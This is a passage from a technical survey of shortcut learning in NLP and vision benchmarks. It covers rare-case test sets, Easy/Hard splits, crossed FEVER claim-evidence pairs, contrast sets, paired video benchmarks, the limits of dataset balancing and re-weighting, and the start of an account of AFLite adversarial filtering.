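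They grouped the test questions by each cue in turn and applied GQA-OOD's two cutoffs. This produced nine sets of rare cases, each with 9,249 to 42,806 questions.

They used these sets to re-examine LMH, a debiasing method that had done well on VQA-CP. LMH trains a network together with a table of answer frequencies for each question opening, so the network gains little from learning what the table already predicts. At test time the network answers without the table. The scores with UpDn as the base network were:

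| Test set | UpDn | UpDn with LMH | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening words | 32.43 | 33.36 | 36.46 |
| Keyword | 45.10 | 43.97 | 51.95 |
| Keyword pair | 56.06 | 54.76 | 64.17 |
| Opening + keyword | 55.29 | 53.23 | 63.22 |
| Key object | 33.39 | 33.72 | 37.69 |
| Object pair | 41.31 | 41.39 | 46.40 |
| Opening + object | 46.45 | 46.15 | 53.54 |
| Keyword + object | 54.29 | 51.14 | 62.46 |
| Opening + keyword + object | 56.92 | 54.97 | 67.44 |
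| Mean of the nine | 46.80 | 45.85 | 53.70 |
| Ordinary VQA-VS test | 65.20 | 56.89 | 72.21 |
| VQA-CP v2 | 41.57 | 52.01 | 47.19 |

LMH raised the score on VQA-CP v2 by 10.4 points but lowered the mean across the nine sets by about 1 point. It gained only 0.9 points even on the set for opening words, the cue it was designed to remove. Most of the improvement on VQA-CP therefore seems to depend on that benchmark's inverted answer frequencies and on the practice of selecting models on its test set.

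Müller and Berens warn that a model may switch to another shortcut. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) offers some support, citing a finding by Li and colleagues that mitigating one shortcut increases dependence on others. VQA-VS is only weak evidence of such switching. LMH lost 8.3 points on the ordinary test, more than on any of the nine sets, so its losses on the keyword sets look more like a general loss of performance than a switch to keywords.

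Another debiasing method, LPF, has a setting that controls how strongly it plays down frequent answers. Raising it from 1 to 5 improved the VQA-CP v2 score from 52.07 to 55.67 but lowered the nine-set mean from 45.03 to 43.31. LXMERT, which has no debiasing, beat UpDn by at least 4 points on every set but scored below LMH on VQA-CP.

The nine sets overlap, so they are not independent tests. About 79% of the questions in the opening-words set are also in the key-object set, where they make up 49% of the questions. LMH's small gain on key objects could come entirely from these shared questions, which are also counted at least twice in the nine-set mean.

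### Easy and Hard subsets

A designer who has no list of cues can instead divide the test set with a partial-input classifier. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on SNLI's hypotheses alone, then labeled the test items it got right Easy and the rest Hard. DIIN, the best of the three full-input models they tested, scored 86.5% on the whole test set, 93.4% on the Easy part and 72.7% on the Hard part. The gap was larger on MNLI, where DIIN scored 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%.

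*HypoNLI* (2020) uses a list of give-away phrases to define the easy and hard subsets. An item is easy if the listed phrases it contains agree with its label, and hard if they conflict with it. For example, hypotheses containing "no" are contradictions 82.7% of the time, but one hard item is labeled entailment and has a premise about a bare-chested man and a hypothesis about "a gentleman with no chest hair". The designer can see which phrase makes an item hard, but phrases missing from the list do not affect the split.

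Hard items still contain cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing the contradictions containing "no" creates a new cue, because the remaining items with "no" are mostly neutral or entailed. A Hard subset is therefore closer to a reversed test set than to a balanced one, and researchers should report its score together with the Easy score.

In *ReClor*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) took more care to keep lucky guesses out of the Easy subset. The dataset consists of four-option logical reasoning questions from law and business school admission tests. They trained five language models on the options alone, each with four random seeds, and counted a test question as Easy if at least one model got it right with all four seeds. A model guessing at random would do this on a given question with probability 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. With five models, luck might account for about 20 of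 the 1,000 test questions, but 440 were Easy.

| Test-taker | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, options only | 69.5% | 22.5% |
| RoBERTa-large, full question | 75.5% | 40.0% |
| The same, trained first on another reading test | 78.9% | 54.3% |
| Graduate students | 57.1% | 67.2% |

When RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, saw only the answer options, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing on the Hard questions, because Yu and colleagues had selected these as questions that similar classifiers get wrong. Seeing the full question raised its score by 6 points on the Easy subset and 17.5 on the Hard one.

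The students are a control for whether the Hard questions are simply harder. They correctly answered 24 of 42 Easy questions and 39 of 58 Hard ones, so they did 10 points better on the Hard questions. That difference is about one standard error, which is too imprecise to show that the Hard questions are easier for people, but it makes a disadvantage anywhere near RoBERTa's 35 points very unlikely.

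Stronger models make the classification less clear. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU with ten options, Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier that reached 51% without the image or the question, so about half of that benchmark would be Easy. But Balepur and colleagues found that current models also get such items right by recalling facts, so not all of them are flawed.

*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, shows that the definition of a shortcut item can reverse the result. Models are much more accurate on items that they can also answer from the options alone. But when *BenchMarker* checks how the models reached those answers and flags only the items where they used a shortcut, accuracy is slightly lower on the flagged items than on the rest. An Easy subset chosen by a strong model may therefore consist largely of questions on subjects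 the model knows well.

### Concentrating cue-consistent items in training

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, argue for making the training data more skewed. Designers often try to remove cues from both training and test data, for example by filtering out items that a weak model can predict. Reif and Schwartz object that nobody can remove every cue, and that the subtle ones that remain are harder to study when hidden in balanced data. If the training set contains almost only cue-consistent items and the test set only cue-conflicting ones, a model has to learn something beyond the cue to succeed. They propose this split as an additional test for existing datasets and do not recommend collecting skewed data on purpose.

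They tried three ways of identifying the cue-conflicting items, all using RoBERTa-base:

- **Training history.** Train the model on the full input and record the probability it gives to the correct label after each pass through the data. The items with the lowest average count as cue-conflicting.
- **Partial input.** Do the same with a model that sees only part of the input, such as the hypothesis.
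- **Minority labels.** Cluster the items by the model's internal representations and find the most common label in each of ten clusters. Items with other labels count as cue-conflicting. Each test item joins the cluster of its nearest training item.

They then removed the cue-conflicting items from training, which left 79–87% of each training set, and removed the cue-consistent items from the test set. The table gives RoBERTa-large's accuracy with the minority-label method. The task in QQP is to judge whether two questions are duplicates, and the other datasets are for language inference. WANLI and ANLI were designed to include fewer cue-consistent items.

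| Dataset | Cue-conflicting test, full training set | Cue-conflicting test, reduced training set | Ordinary test, full training set | Ordinary test, reduced training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.9 | 50.5 | 90.4 | 88.4 |
| QQP | 73.5 | 31.3 | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| WANLI | 60.2 | 25.8 | 76.2 | 74.9 |
| ANLI | 44.3 | 12.3 | 55.4 | 51.2 |

(The last column averages over all three methods.)

Accuracy on the cue-conflicting items fell by 32.5 points on average, compared with 16.2 for the partial-input method and 8.4 for the training-history method. The smaller amount of training data does not explain the drop, because training on a random subset of the same size barely lowered the scores. QQP has only two labels, so 31.3% accuracy is well below chance, as expected of a model that follows the cue.

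HANS, a separate challenge set, gives more direct evidence of a shortcut. It contains sentence pairs that share most of their words although one sentence does not follow from the other. The model trained on all of MNLI got 56.5% of these pairs right, and the model trained on the reduced set got 2.9%. The latter model had apparently learned to treat shared words as a sign of entailment.

Putting 20% of the removed items back into training closed about half the gap. Restoring more items closed the rest slowly, and even with 70% restored, the model did not match the original. Two debiasing methods, applied to the reduced training sets, gained at most 1.8 points.

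This design has some of VQA-CP's weaknesses. On MNLI and QQP, each cluster has only one label left in training, and that label is always wrong in the test. On QQP, a model that recognised the clusters and gave the opposite of each one's training label would get the whole cue-conflicting test right, but it would get about 18% of the ordinary test right. The ordinary score is therefore needed too. The reduced tests are also small, with 637 items for WANLI and 938 for ANLI.

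### Wrong labels and arbitrary cutoffs

Any method that selects the items a classifier gets wrong also selects mislabelled items. Suppose 5% of the labels in a three-label dataset are wrong, and a partial-input classifier predicts the true label 67% of the time and otherwise picks either of the other labels equally often. The classifier will contradict most of the wrong labels, so they make up about 12% of the Hard subset and 1% of the Easy one. A model that makes no mistakes would then score 88% on Hard and 99% on Easy. This gap of about 10 points is half of DIIN's gap on SNLI, even though the model uses no shortcut.

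The questions that models find hardest can also be the ones with the most wrong reference answers. For *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four versions of a question for each of 540 images. All eleven models they tested did worst on the version that Gemini wrote from the image alone, scoring between 10% and 42%. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the reference answers for that version, compared with 12–22% for the others. Without the review, a model that answered every question correctly could have lost more than 40 points on that version.

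GQA-OOD has a control for difficulty, but the control cannot detect labelling errors. Kervadec and colleagues gave a network the annotated list of objects in each image instead of the image itself. Its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was, which suggests that the rare questions require no harder reasoning. But GQA's answers come from the same annotations, so if an annotator marked a red rose as blue, this network would still give the answer scored as correct, while a model given the photograph would not. The control also does not show whether the other models relied on frequencies or had trouble recognising unusual objects.

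Label errors are less of a concern for Reif and Schwartz's main comparison, because it uses the same test set for both models. Wrong labels lower both scores, so they could explain the drop only if the removed training items had led the model to reproduce the same errors.

The cutoff for rarity is arbitrary. LXMERT gave a common answer to 25% of the rare questions in GQA-OOD when the cutoff multiplier was 1.2, and to 42% when it was 0.3. Kervadec and colleagues therefore plot accuracy over a range of cutoffs, which is more informative than any single figure. *From Head to Tail* (2025) also uses several thresholds to score vision-language models on rare parts of ScienceQA and VQA v2, but it defines rarity by the concepts in an item. A question about an unusual object can still have the usual answer, so such a subset does not specifically test whether models rely on cues.

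### Cue-conflicting images for current models

Outsiders who don't know what a model was trained on can't measure rarity by counting answers in its training set. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) defines rarity by probability instead. The question alone should strongly suggest one answer and make the correct answer unlikely, and the image should make the suggested answer clearly wrong. The probabilities can come from people's expectations or from a model.

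Several recent benchmarks create such items by editing pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a leg to a chicken, and use the unedited picture as the cue-consistent item. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLMBias, which was built this way and consists mostly of counting questions. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses 554 pairs of images with small changes to the number of legs, wheels and other parts. PriVE-Bench, from *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026), also includes missing parts, altered logos and inconsistent brain scans.

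| Benchmark | Models | Correct, unedited | Correct, edited | Usual answer given, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLMBias | Average of five | 100% | 17.1% | 75.7% |
| CounterCount | Average of sixteen | 91.6% | 49.5% | 39.1% |
| PriVE-Bench | GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% |
| PriVE-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% |

The last column separates errors caused by relying on expectations from other errors. On CounterCount, 77% of the wrong answers on edited images gave the usual count, whereas poor counting alone would have spread them over several numbers. People got 98.9% of the unedited images and 97.5% of the edited ones right, so the edits did not make the pictures confusing.

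Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference to the models in CounterCount. The cue is the parrot in the picture, so an audit that removes the image would miss it.

Scores on ordinary images can also mislead about which model is better. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on CounterCount's unedited images, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the edited ones right. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, got 64.6% of the edited images right. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, so these scores may understate what the models can do. Turning it on for four open-weight models raised their average accuracy on edited images by 3.8 points.

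Some of the edited images are hard for reasons other than the conflicting cue. In CounterCount, accuracy on the edited images fell from 69% when the correct count was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy showed no such decline on the unedited images, where a model can recall the count of a familiar object. The drop in accuracy from unedited to edited images therefore reflects both reliance on the cue and weak counting, especially for larger numbers.

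PriVE-Bench's scores are not directly comparable with the others, because its prompts state what is normally true before asking about the image, while VLMBias uses neutral wording. Sun and colleagues also tested whether the models had missed the edited detail. Adding a magnified view of it raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points, so failure to detect the edit probably explains part of that model's errors. None of the six open-weight models gained more than half a point from its best magnified or cropped view.

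## Writing paired items so that a phrase predicts nothing

A designer who balances a test set by choosing among existing items soon runs out of the rarest combination of cue and label. Writing new items removes that limit. If the designer also combines the new items in the right way, no phrase in the test set predicts the label, not even one that nobody has noticed.

### Crossing two claims with two pieces of evidence

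Schuster and colleagues built such a test set for FEVER in 2019, after their phrase counts had shown how often "did not" and similar wording gave away the label. The procedure is:

1. Take a claim and its evidence from the development set, with the label "supported" or "refuted".
2. Write a second claim and a second piece of evidence that have the same relation to each other but state a contrary fact.
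3. Make sure that each claim has the opposite relation to the other claim's evidence.
4. Combine both claims with both pieces of evidence, which gives four items.

One of their originals is about the actor Tim Roth:

| | Original evidence: Roth is an English actor | New evidence: Roth is an American actor |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim: "Tim Roth is an English actor" | supported | refuted |
| New claim: "Tim Roth is an American actor" | refuted | supported |

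Each row contains one supported and one refuted item, so a phrase that occurs in k of the test set's claims occurs in k supported items and k refuted ones. That makes p(refuted | phrase) = k/(k + k) = 0.5. The columns give the same result for phrases in the evidence. This holds for phrases of any length, including the whole claim. It also covers remembered facts, because a model that knows Roth is English and ignores the evidence gets two of the four items right.

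Cues that depend on both sentences can remain. In the Roth example, a rule that only checks whether the same nationality appears in the claim and the evidence gets all four items right. Schuster and colleagues also chose a slightly unbalanced set of originals, 99 supported and 140 refuted, so items in which both sentences are original, or both are new, are refuted 59% of the time. A model that could recognise the new sentences by their style could use this. Starting from equal numbers of supported and refuted claims would have prevented it.

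The 239 originals produced 956 items. Two people labelled 285 of them and agreed with the intended labels in 94% of cases, so the items are not especially confusing. Models did much worse (ESIM is an older network for comparing two sentences):

| Model | Development set | Generated pairs | Development set, re-weighted training | Generated pairs, re-weighted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8 | 58.7 | – | – |
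| ESIM | 80.8 | 55.9 | 76.0 | 59.3 |
| BERT | 86.2 | 58.3 | 84.6 | 61.6 |

(The development scores cover only supported and refuted claims, which is why NSMN's is higher than the 69.7% it scored with all three labels.)

The 717 generated pairs leave out the 239 originals and are not balanced, so 50% is the wrong baseline for scores on them. Each original claim occurs among them only once, with the opposite of its original label. A model that ignored the evidence and had been right about every original would get only a third of the generated pairs right. This baseline applies to NSMN, because Schuster and colleagues drew the originals from claims that it had classified correctly. NSMN scored 58.7%, well above a third, so it must have made some use of the evidence. On all 956 items it would have scored about 69%, compared with exactly 50% for any model that ignores the evidence.

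### Giving more weight to unusual training items

Schuster and colleagues considered a large crossed training set too expensive to write. They instead gave more weight to the training claims in which a phrase occurs with an unusual label. Each item i gets an extra weight αᵢ, which is zero or more. The weighted share of label c among the items containing phrase j is then

b(j, c) = Σ (1 + αᵢ) over items with phrase j and label c ÷ Σ (1 + αᵢ) over all items with phrase j.

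A program looks for the weights that minimise

Σⱼ max_c b(j, c) + λ‖α‖.

The first part is smallest when every phrase is spread evenly over the labels, and the second keeps the weights from becoming extreme. Training then multiplies each item's loss by 1 + αᵢ but is otherwise unchanged.

Suppose again that a phrase occurs in 180 false claims and 20 true ones. To balance it, each of the 20 true claims needs a total weight of 9, so αᵢ = 8. Real claims contain many phrases, so the weights are a compromise among them. Among claims containing "did not" in FEVER's training set, the weights reduced the share of refuted claims from 83% to 35%, close to the one-third expected for an uninformative phrase with three labels.

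With these weights, BERT gained 3.3 points on the generated pairs and lost 1.6 on the development set. Neither change alone shows whether BERT became better or worse at checking claims. The development set shares the training set's cues, so a model can lose points there just by relying on those cues less. On the generated pairs, a model that ignored the evidence and guessed the opposite of what the cues suggest could get up to two-thirds right, more than BERT did. BERT probably did not gain its points this way, because guessing the opposite would have lowered its development score by far more than 1.6 points.

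Together, the two results suggest that BERT came to rely somewhat less on the cues and more on the evidence. Combining them into a net gain of 1.7 points would be meaningless, because the total depends on how many cue-consistent items each set happens to contain. BERT's gain itself is also small, at about 24 of 717 pairs, and each score has a standard error of nearly 2 points. ESIM gained about as much, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but it lost 4.8 points on the development set. Scoring cue-consistent and cue-conflicting development claims separately would have helped explain that loss. If re-weighting only weakens the shortcut, the loss should be confined to the cue-consistent claims, whereas a loss on both would suggest that the model had become worse overall.

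### VitaminC: pairs from Wikipedia's edit history

*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) uses Wikipedia revisions as an easier source of contrary evidence. When an editor changes a fact, the old and new versions of the sentence are nearly identical but support different claims. Annotators read 304,671 revised sentences and marked the 35% in which a fact had changed. For each of these, writers composed one claim that the old version supports and the new one refutes, and another for which the reverse is true. After an update to Toyota's hybrid sales, for example, one claim was that the Prius had sold fewer than 5 million units, and the other was that it had sold more.

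This produced about 326,000 claim-evidence pairs. Another 163,000 came from FEVER by the crossing method. The writers were also told not to copy exact phrases and numbers from the evidence, so that a model could not rely on matching words.

A classifier given only the claims scored 50% on the part built from real revisions, the same as always answering "supported". Every claim in that part has one piece of evidence that supports it and one that either refutes it or leaves it undecided, so no rule that uses only the claim can be right more than half the time. The score confirms that the pairing worked, but it does not show that the claims are free of cues. A model that also reads the evidence could still use a phrase in the claim to tell "refuted" from "not enough information".

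Training on these pairs helped more than re-weighting had. ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, changed its verdict on only 56% of FEVER claims when given contrasting evidence. Adding VitaminC to its training data raised this to 86%. Its accuracy on the symmetric test set rose from 81.2% to 91.6%, while its accuracy on FEVER itself fell by less than a point. Some of the improvement probably comes from more varied training data, because adding the inference dataset MNLI instead raised the symmetric score to 85.7%. A third of VitaminC comes from the method that produced the symmetric test set, so the model had also trained on similar items.

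### Contrast sets

Crossing needs an input with two parts, such as a claim and its evidence. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method that also works for a single text. The designers of a dataset list the abilities it should test, take a sample of test items, and edit each one only as much as needed to change the correct answer. In a negative film review, for instance, Gardner and colleagues changed a complaint that the film fails to connect with its audience into praise for the deep connection it creates. The designers do not look at any model's answers while editing, because that would tailor the items to that model's weaknesses.

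The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. A model gets credit for consistency only if it answers every item in the set correctly. Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets, five of which are shown here with the models of the time:

| Dataset | Original test | Edited items | Whole set correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM (arguments for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
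| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2 (statements about two photographs) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP (questions that need arithmetic) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

The researchers also tested themselves on four of the ten datasets, with different people writing and answering the items. They scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the edited items than on the originals, so greater difficulty explains only a small part of the drop in the models' scores.

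The edited items are not balanced on their own. Any word the editor leaves in a film review now appears with the opposite label, so a model could do well on the edited items by predicting the opposite of what the unchanged words suggest. Measuring consistency prevents this because a model must get both the original and the edited version right. A model that relies only on the unchanged words, whether it follows or inverts them, gives the same answer to both versions and so gets one wrong.

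With two labels and one edited version per original, consistency can also be used to calculate how often a model gave both versions the same answer, and so failed to distinguish them. This share is the accuracy on originals plus the accuracy on edited items, minus twice the consistency. For IMDb it is 93.8 + 84.2 − 155.6, or about 22%. The result is approximate because the 93.8 covers the whole test set. Consistency scores are harder to compare across datasets. BoolQ has almost five edited versions per original, so a model has more chances to make a mistake than on IMDb, which has one.

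A contrast set can show that a model fails, but a good score does not prove that the model has the intended ability, because nobody can write every relevant edit.

### Paired benchmarks for recent models

*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 groups of four items. Each group combines two videos with two questions. The videos show the same people and objects and differ only in how events unfold. For example, a person shakes a cup in one video and holds it still in the other. Each question has a different correct answer for each video, so neither the wording nor a single frame should reveal it.

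| | Single answers | Same question right for both videos | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.2 | 30.6 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 66.9 | 38.1 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5 | 77.3 | 58.5 | 46.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2 | 60.2 | 48.2 |
| People | 99.3 | 98.8 | 98.2 |

GPT-5 has the highest accuracy on single answers, but Gemini 3 Pro solves more complete groups. By the same arithmetic as for IMDb, GPT-5 answered a question the same way for both videos about 38% of the time. Most models saw only one frame per second, so they may have missed fast movements, although Li and colleagues found that more frames or more reasoning helped little. These models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

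Minimal Video Pairs, a larger benchmark with 55,000 questions about physical events, showed a similar gap. According to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), the best model scored 40.2%, people scored 92.9%, and guessing would give 25%.

Scoring by pairs matters for text as well. *Lost with a Map* (2026) uses twin conversations with different correct values to test whether models track which value is currently valid. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got 43.4% of the items right but only 2.7% of the pairs, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model got 72.1% of the pairs right.

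Paired items can be easy for strong models. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tests whether models can tell if a message in mixed Hindi and English uses a misogynistic slur or merely mentions or condemns it. The best classical classifier got 92.8% of the items right but was consistent on only 81.9% of the pairs. A strong language model with a suitable prompt reached the ceiling, perhaps because the items are clean and follow templates.

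### Cost

Pairs take skilled work, but a test set does not need many. For most of the ten contrast-set datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits took 17 to 50 hours. Grammatical parsing was the exception, at 15 minutes per sentence. Crossing is efficient because one new claim and one new piece of evidence produce three new test items. Video pairs take more work. Reviewing *TimeBlind* took 62.2 hours, excluding the time spent making the videos, more than half of which people had to record specifically for it.

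Training sets are a different matter. Even with Wikipedia supplying the evidence, VitaminC needed a group of 70 people to write and review claims.

### New cues from the editors

Editors have habits too. In their 2021 paper on competency problems, Gardner and colleagues worked out when edited items would be free of single-word cues. Suppose that a word goes with the positive label in a share p of the originals, that editors leave the word in place, and that a share s of the edits changes the label. Among the edited items, the word's share of positive labels is

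p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s.

With p = 0.9, always changing the label gives 0.1, so the cue is as strong as before but predicts the opposite label. Changing the label half the time gives 0.5. Gardner and colleagues therefore advise editors to change the label in about half of their edits, whichever words they edit, and to keep checking the phrase counts. They treat the result as a guideline because it assumes that edits to different words are independent, which is never quite true of language.

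They checked two existing contrast sets. In BoolQ, edits involving a typical word changed the label 43% of the time, and almost all the single-word cues disappeared, though the small number of edited questions may also have hidden some weak cues. In IMDb, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about the same cues as the originals. This is probably because editors made negative reviews positive by swapping negative words for positive ones, so words like "perfect" still went with positive reviews.

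Crossing avoids this problem for cues within one sentence, because each sentence appears once with each label, however odd its phrasing. Designers who cannot cross their items have to audit the edited ones as they would any other dataset.

Questions written by language models still need an audit. In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 115 video benchmarks to see whether a model without the video could come within 5 points of the accuracy of a model with it. It could for 19% of the benchmarks released up to 2024 and 34% of those from 2025 and 2026. They suggest that the increase may be due to the use of language models to write questions, but their audit did not isolate that cause.

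### Whether full balance is possible or desirable

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing can never remove every shortcut. Their example is a training set of four short reviews:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can still memorise word pairs. If it learns "very good" as a sign of praise, it will misread "not very good". The designer could balance word pairs as well, then triples, and so on. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, identical texts have opposite labels, so there is nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that any intermediate level of balancing removes all the shortcuts while preserving the task.

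For tasks with two inputs, crossing is a reasonable place to stop. It balances everything within the claim and within the evidence, but not the relation between them, which is what the task is about. Some shortcuts, such as matching words, also depend on that relation, so Schwartz and Stanovsky are right that the balance is incomplete. Crossing still removes a large and well-defined class of shortcuts.

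They also argue that balancing discards useful knowledge. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who is told nothing else should assume so. A model could not learn this default from data in which gifts please and displease people equally often. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which designers may want models not to learn.

This is mainly an argument about training data. A balanced test set leaves a model's knowledge intact and only stops rewarding it for using a default that the input contradicts. Designers of fact-checking tests want this. Schuster and colleagues give the example of a claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had never won Wimbledon, which was true until July 2019. A model that relies on memory instead of current evidence will get such claims wrong. In a test of common sense, however, the default may be the correct answer, and balancing it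 away would change the task.

Schwartz and Stanovsky concede that balancing removes some shortcuts and improves generalisation. Their recommendations include letting models abstain. They gave a sentiment classifier a review whose writer said only that the film had, to their great surprise, turned out differently than expected. The classifier labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence. PFaithBench, the benchmark in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026), tests abstention by pairing passages that answer a question with near-copies that lack the key information. It reports the gap between a model's accuracy at answering and its accuracy at abstaining. A model that always answers would do well on the original passages but have a very large gap.

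### Biases that remain after re-weighting

Even if a designer balances the training data, models may still follow the old cues. Serrano, Dodge and Smith, in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, re-weighted four datasets to even out the labels for thousands of words at once. They measured how far each word's label shares were from equal, averaged over all words and labels. They did the same for 200 random word pairs, except that they compared these with the dataset's overall label shares:

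| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

On the fourth dataset, MNLI, re-weighting made even the single words less balanced, so they left it out of the remaining experiments. The increase for word pairs is the problem Schwartz and Stanovsky had predicted, and it gives a model another way to learn the old associations.

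Serrano and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the re-weighted data. Among test items containing the strongest cue words, they compared accuracy on items with the word's usual label and items with an unusual one. To check whether the difference could be chance, they calculated how often it would arise if the model's correct answers were shuffled among the items. For SNLI and QQP, the probability was at most about 1 in 80,000 after re-weighting. For QNLI, where re-weighting had left the least imbalance, the fine-tuned models no longer showed a detectable bias. However, they had shown only weak signs of bias before re-weighting, and a smaller network trained from scratch on the re-weighted QNLI data was still clearly biased.

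These probabilities show that a bias exists but not how large it is. They were less extreme for RoBERTa after re-weighting, so the bias may have shrunk considerably. Harder or mislabelled items may also account for part of the difference in accuracy. Re-weighting removed only about 30% of the average imbalance in SNLI, so the dataset was still far from balanced.

The result is a stronger argument against re-weighting than against writing new items. In SNLI's training set, 2,368 items with the word "nobody" are contradictions and 13 are not. To balance the three labels, each of the 13 would need about 364 times the weight of a contradiction. A model could memorise those 13 items without learning anything general about "nobody", whereas new items would use the word in many different sentences.

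A related drawback of balancing by discarding data is that it shrinks the training set. *When More is Less* (2023) combined medical data from two hospitals and made a disease equally common in each, so that recognising the hospital would no longer help predict the disease. This often, but not always, improved accuracy on the group of patients for whom the model did worst. The inconsistency was partly due to the smaller training set, since balancing helped more consistently when the balanced and unbalanced sets were the same size.

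## Removing items that a weak model can predict

A filter trains simple classifiers on part of a collection and deletes the remaining items that they reliably get right, on the assumption that such items probably contain a cue. This avoids the skilled work of writing pairs, and the designer doesn't need to know the cue, as they would to balance the data by discarding items. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) studied the best-known filter, AFLite (short for "lightweight adversarial filtering"), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*.

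### How AFLite works

These are the steps, with the settings for SNLI:

1. Fine-tune a language model, called the adversary, on a random tenth of the data, and set that tenth aside. Use the adversary to turn every other item into a list of numbers, its features.
2. Pick 50,000 items at random, train a linear classifier on their features, and let it predict the labels of all the others. Do this 64 times with different random picks.
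3. Give each item a predictability score, the share of correct predictions among those from classifiers that did not train on it. An item with 52 correct predictions out of 58 scores 0.90.
4. Delete the 10,000 items with the highest scores, but none that scores below 0.75.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining items. Stop after a round in which fewer than 10,000 items reach 0.75.

The repetition matters because each deletion changes what the remaining items have in common. Take the 200 claims with a give-away phrase from the first section, of which 180 are false, and suppose the classifiers use only the phrase. They will label all 200 false, so the false claims score near 1 and the true ones near 0. Deleting all 180 false claims at once would leave 20 true ones, so the phrase would then predict the opposite label. If the filter instead deletes 40 at a time, 20 false and 20 true claims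 remain after four rounds. The classifiers can no longer predict these reliably, so the filter stops.

Le Bras and colleagues first tried AFLite on artificial data with a known shortcut. The task was to tell which of two concentric circles a point belongs to, which a linear classifier cannot do from the coordinates alone. They gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed the answer. In the version with the widest separation between the circles, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 83.5% before filtering to 50.7% after. The accuracy of a classifier that can draw curved boundaries fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%, so the filter had removed most of the shortcut and left the task solvable.

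On SNLI, they filtered the data with several adversaries and trained new models on what remained:

| | Full SNLI | Random subset | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training items | 550,000 | 92,000 | 138,000 | 92,000 |
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6 | 88.3 | 78.9 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 53.6 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 82.3 | 77.8 |

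The random subset shows that 4.3 points of the 30-point drop come from having less training data. A simpler filter, which used one model and deleted the most predictable items in a single pass, lowered RoBERTa's score only to 72.1.

The human score fell by 10 points too. AFLite's classifiers use features of the whole item, so they can detect cues that involve both sentences. But they also predict items that are just easy, so the filter deletes those along with the items that contain cues. The hypothesis-only score of 48.5 is also hard to interpret because the filtered data contains many more neutral items, so always answering "neutral" may get more than a third right.

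Better evidence that AFLite weakens shortcuts comes from HANS, the challenge set of misleadingly similar sentences. RoBERTa trained on a milder filtered version of SNLI, with 182,000 items, beat RoBERTa trained on all of SNLI on each of the three kinds of HANS pair (94.1% against 88.4%, 46.3% against 28.2%, and 38.5% against 21.7%). A random subset of the same size did worse than the full data on all three. Filtering does not always make up for the lost data, though. An image classifier trained on a filtered 40% of ImageNet got 10.4% of ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, right. It got 8.5% with a random 40% and 20.6% with all of ImageNet. (Reif and Schwartz would do the opposite and keep the predictable items in training, to make shortcuts easier to study.)

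### Filtering before the split or only the test set

Le Bras and colleagues filter the collection before splitting it, so the training and test sets still have the same statistics. A model has little chance to learn the deleted cues from the filtered data. Its low score may reflect a harder test, less useful training data or both.

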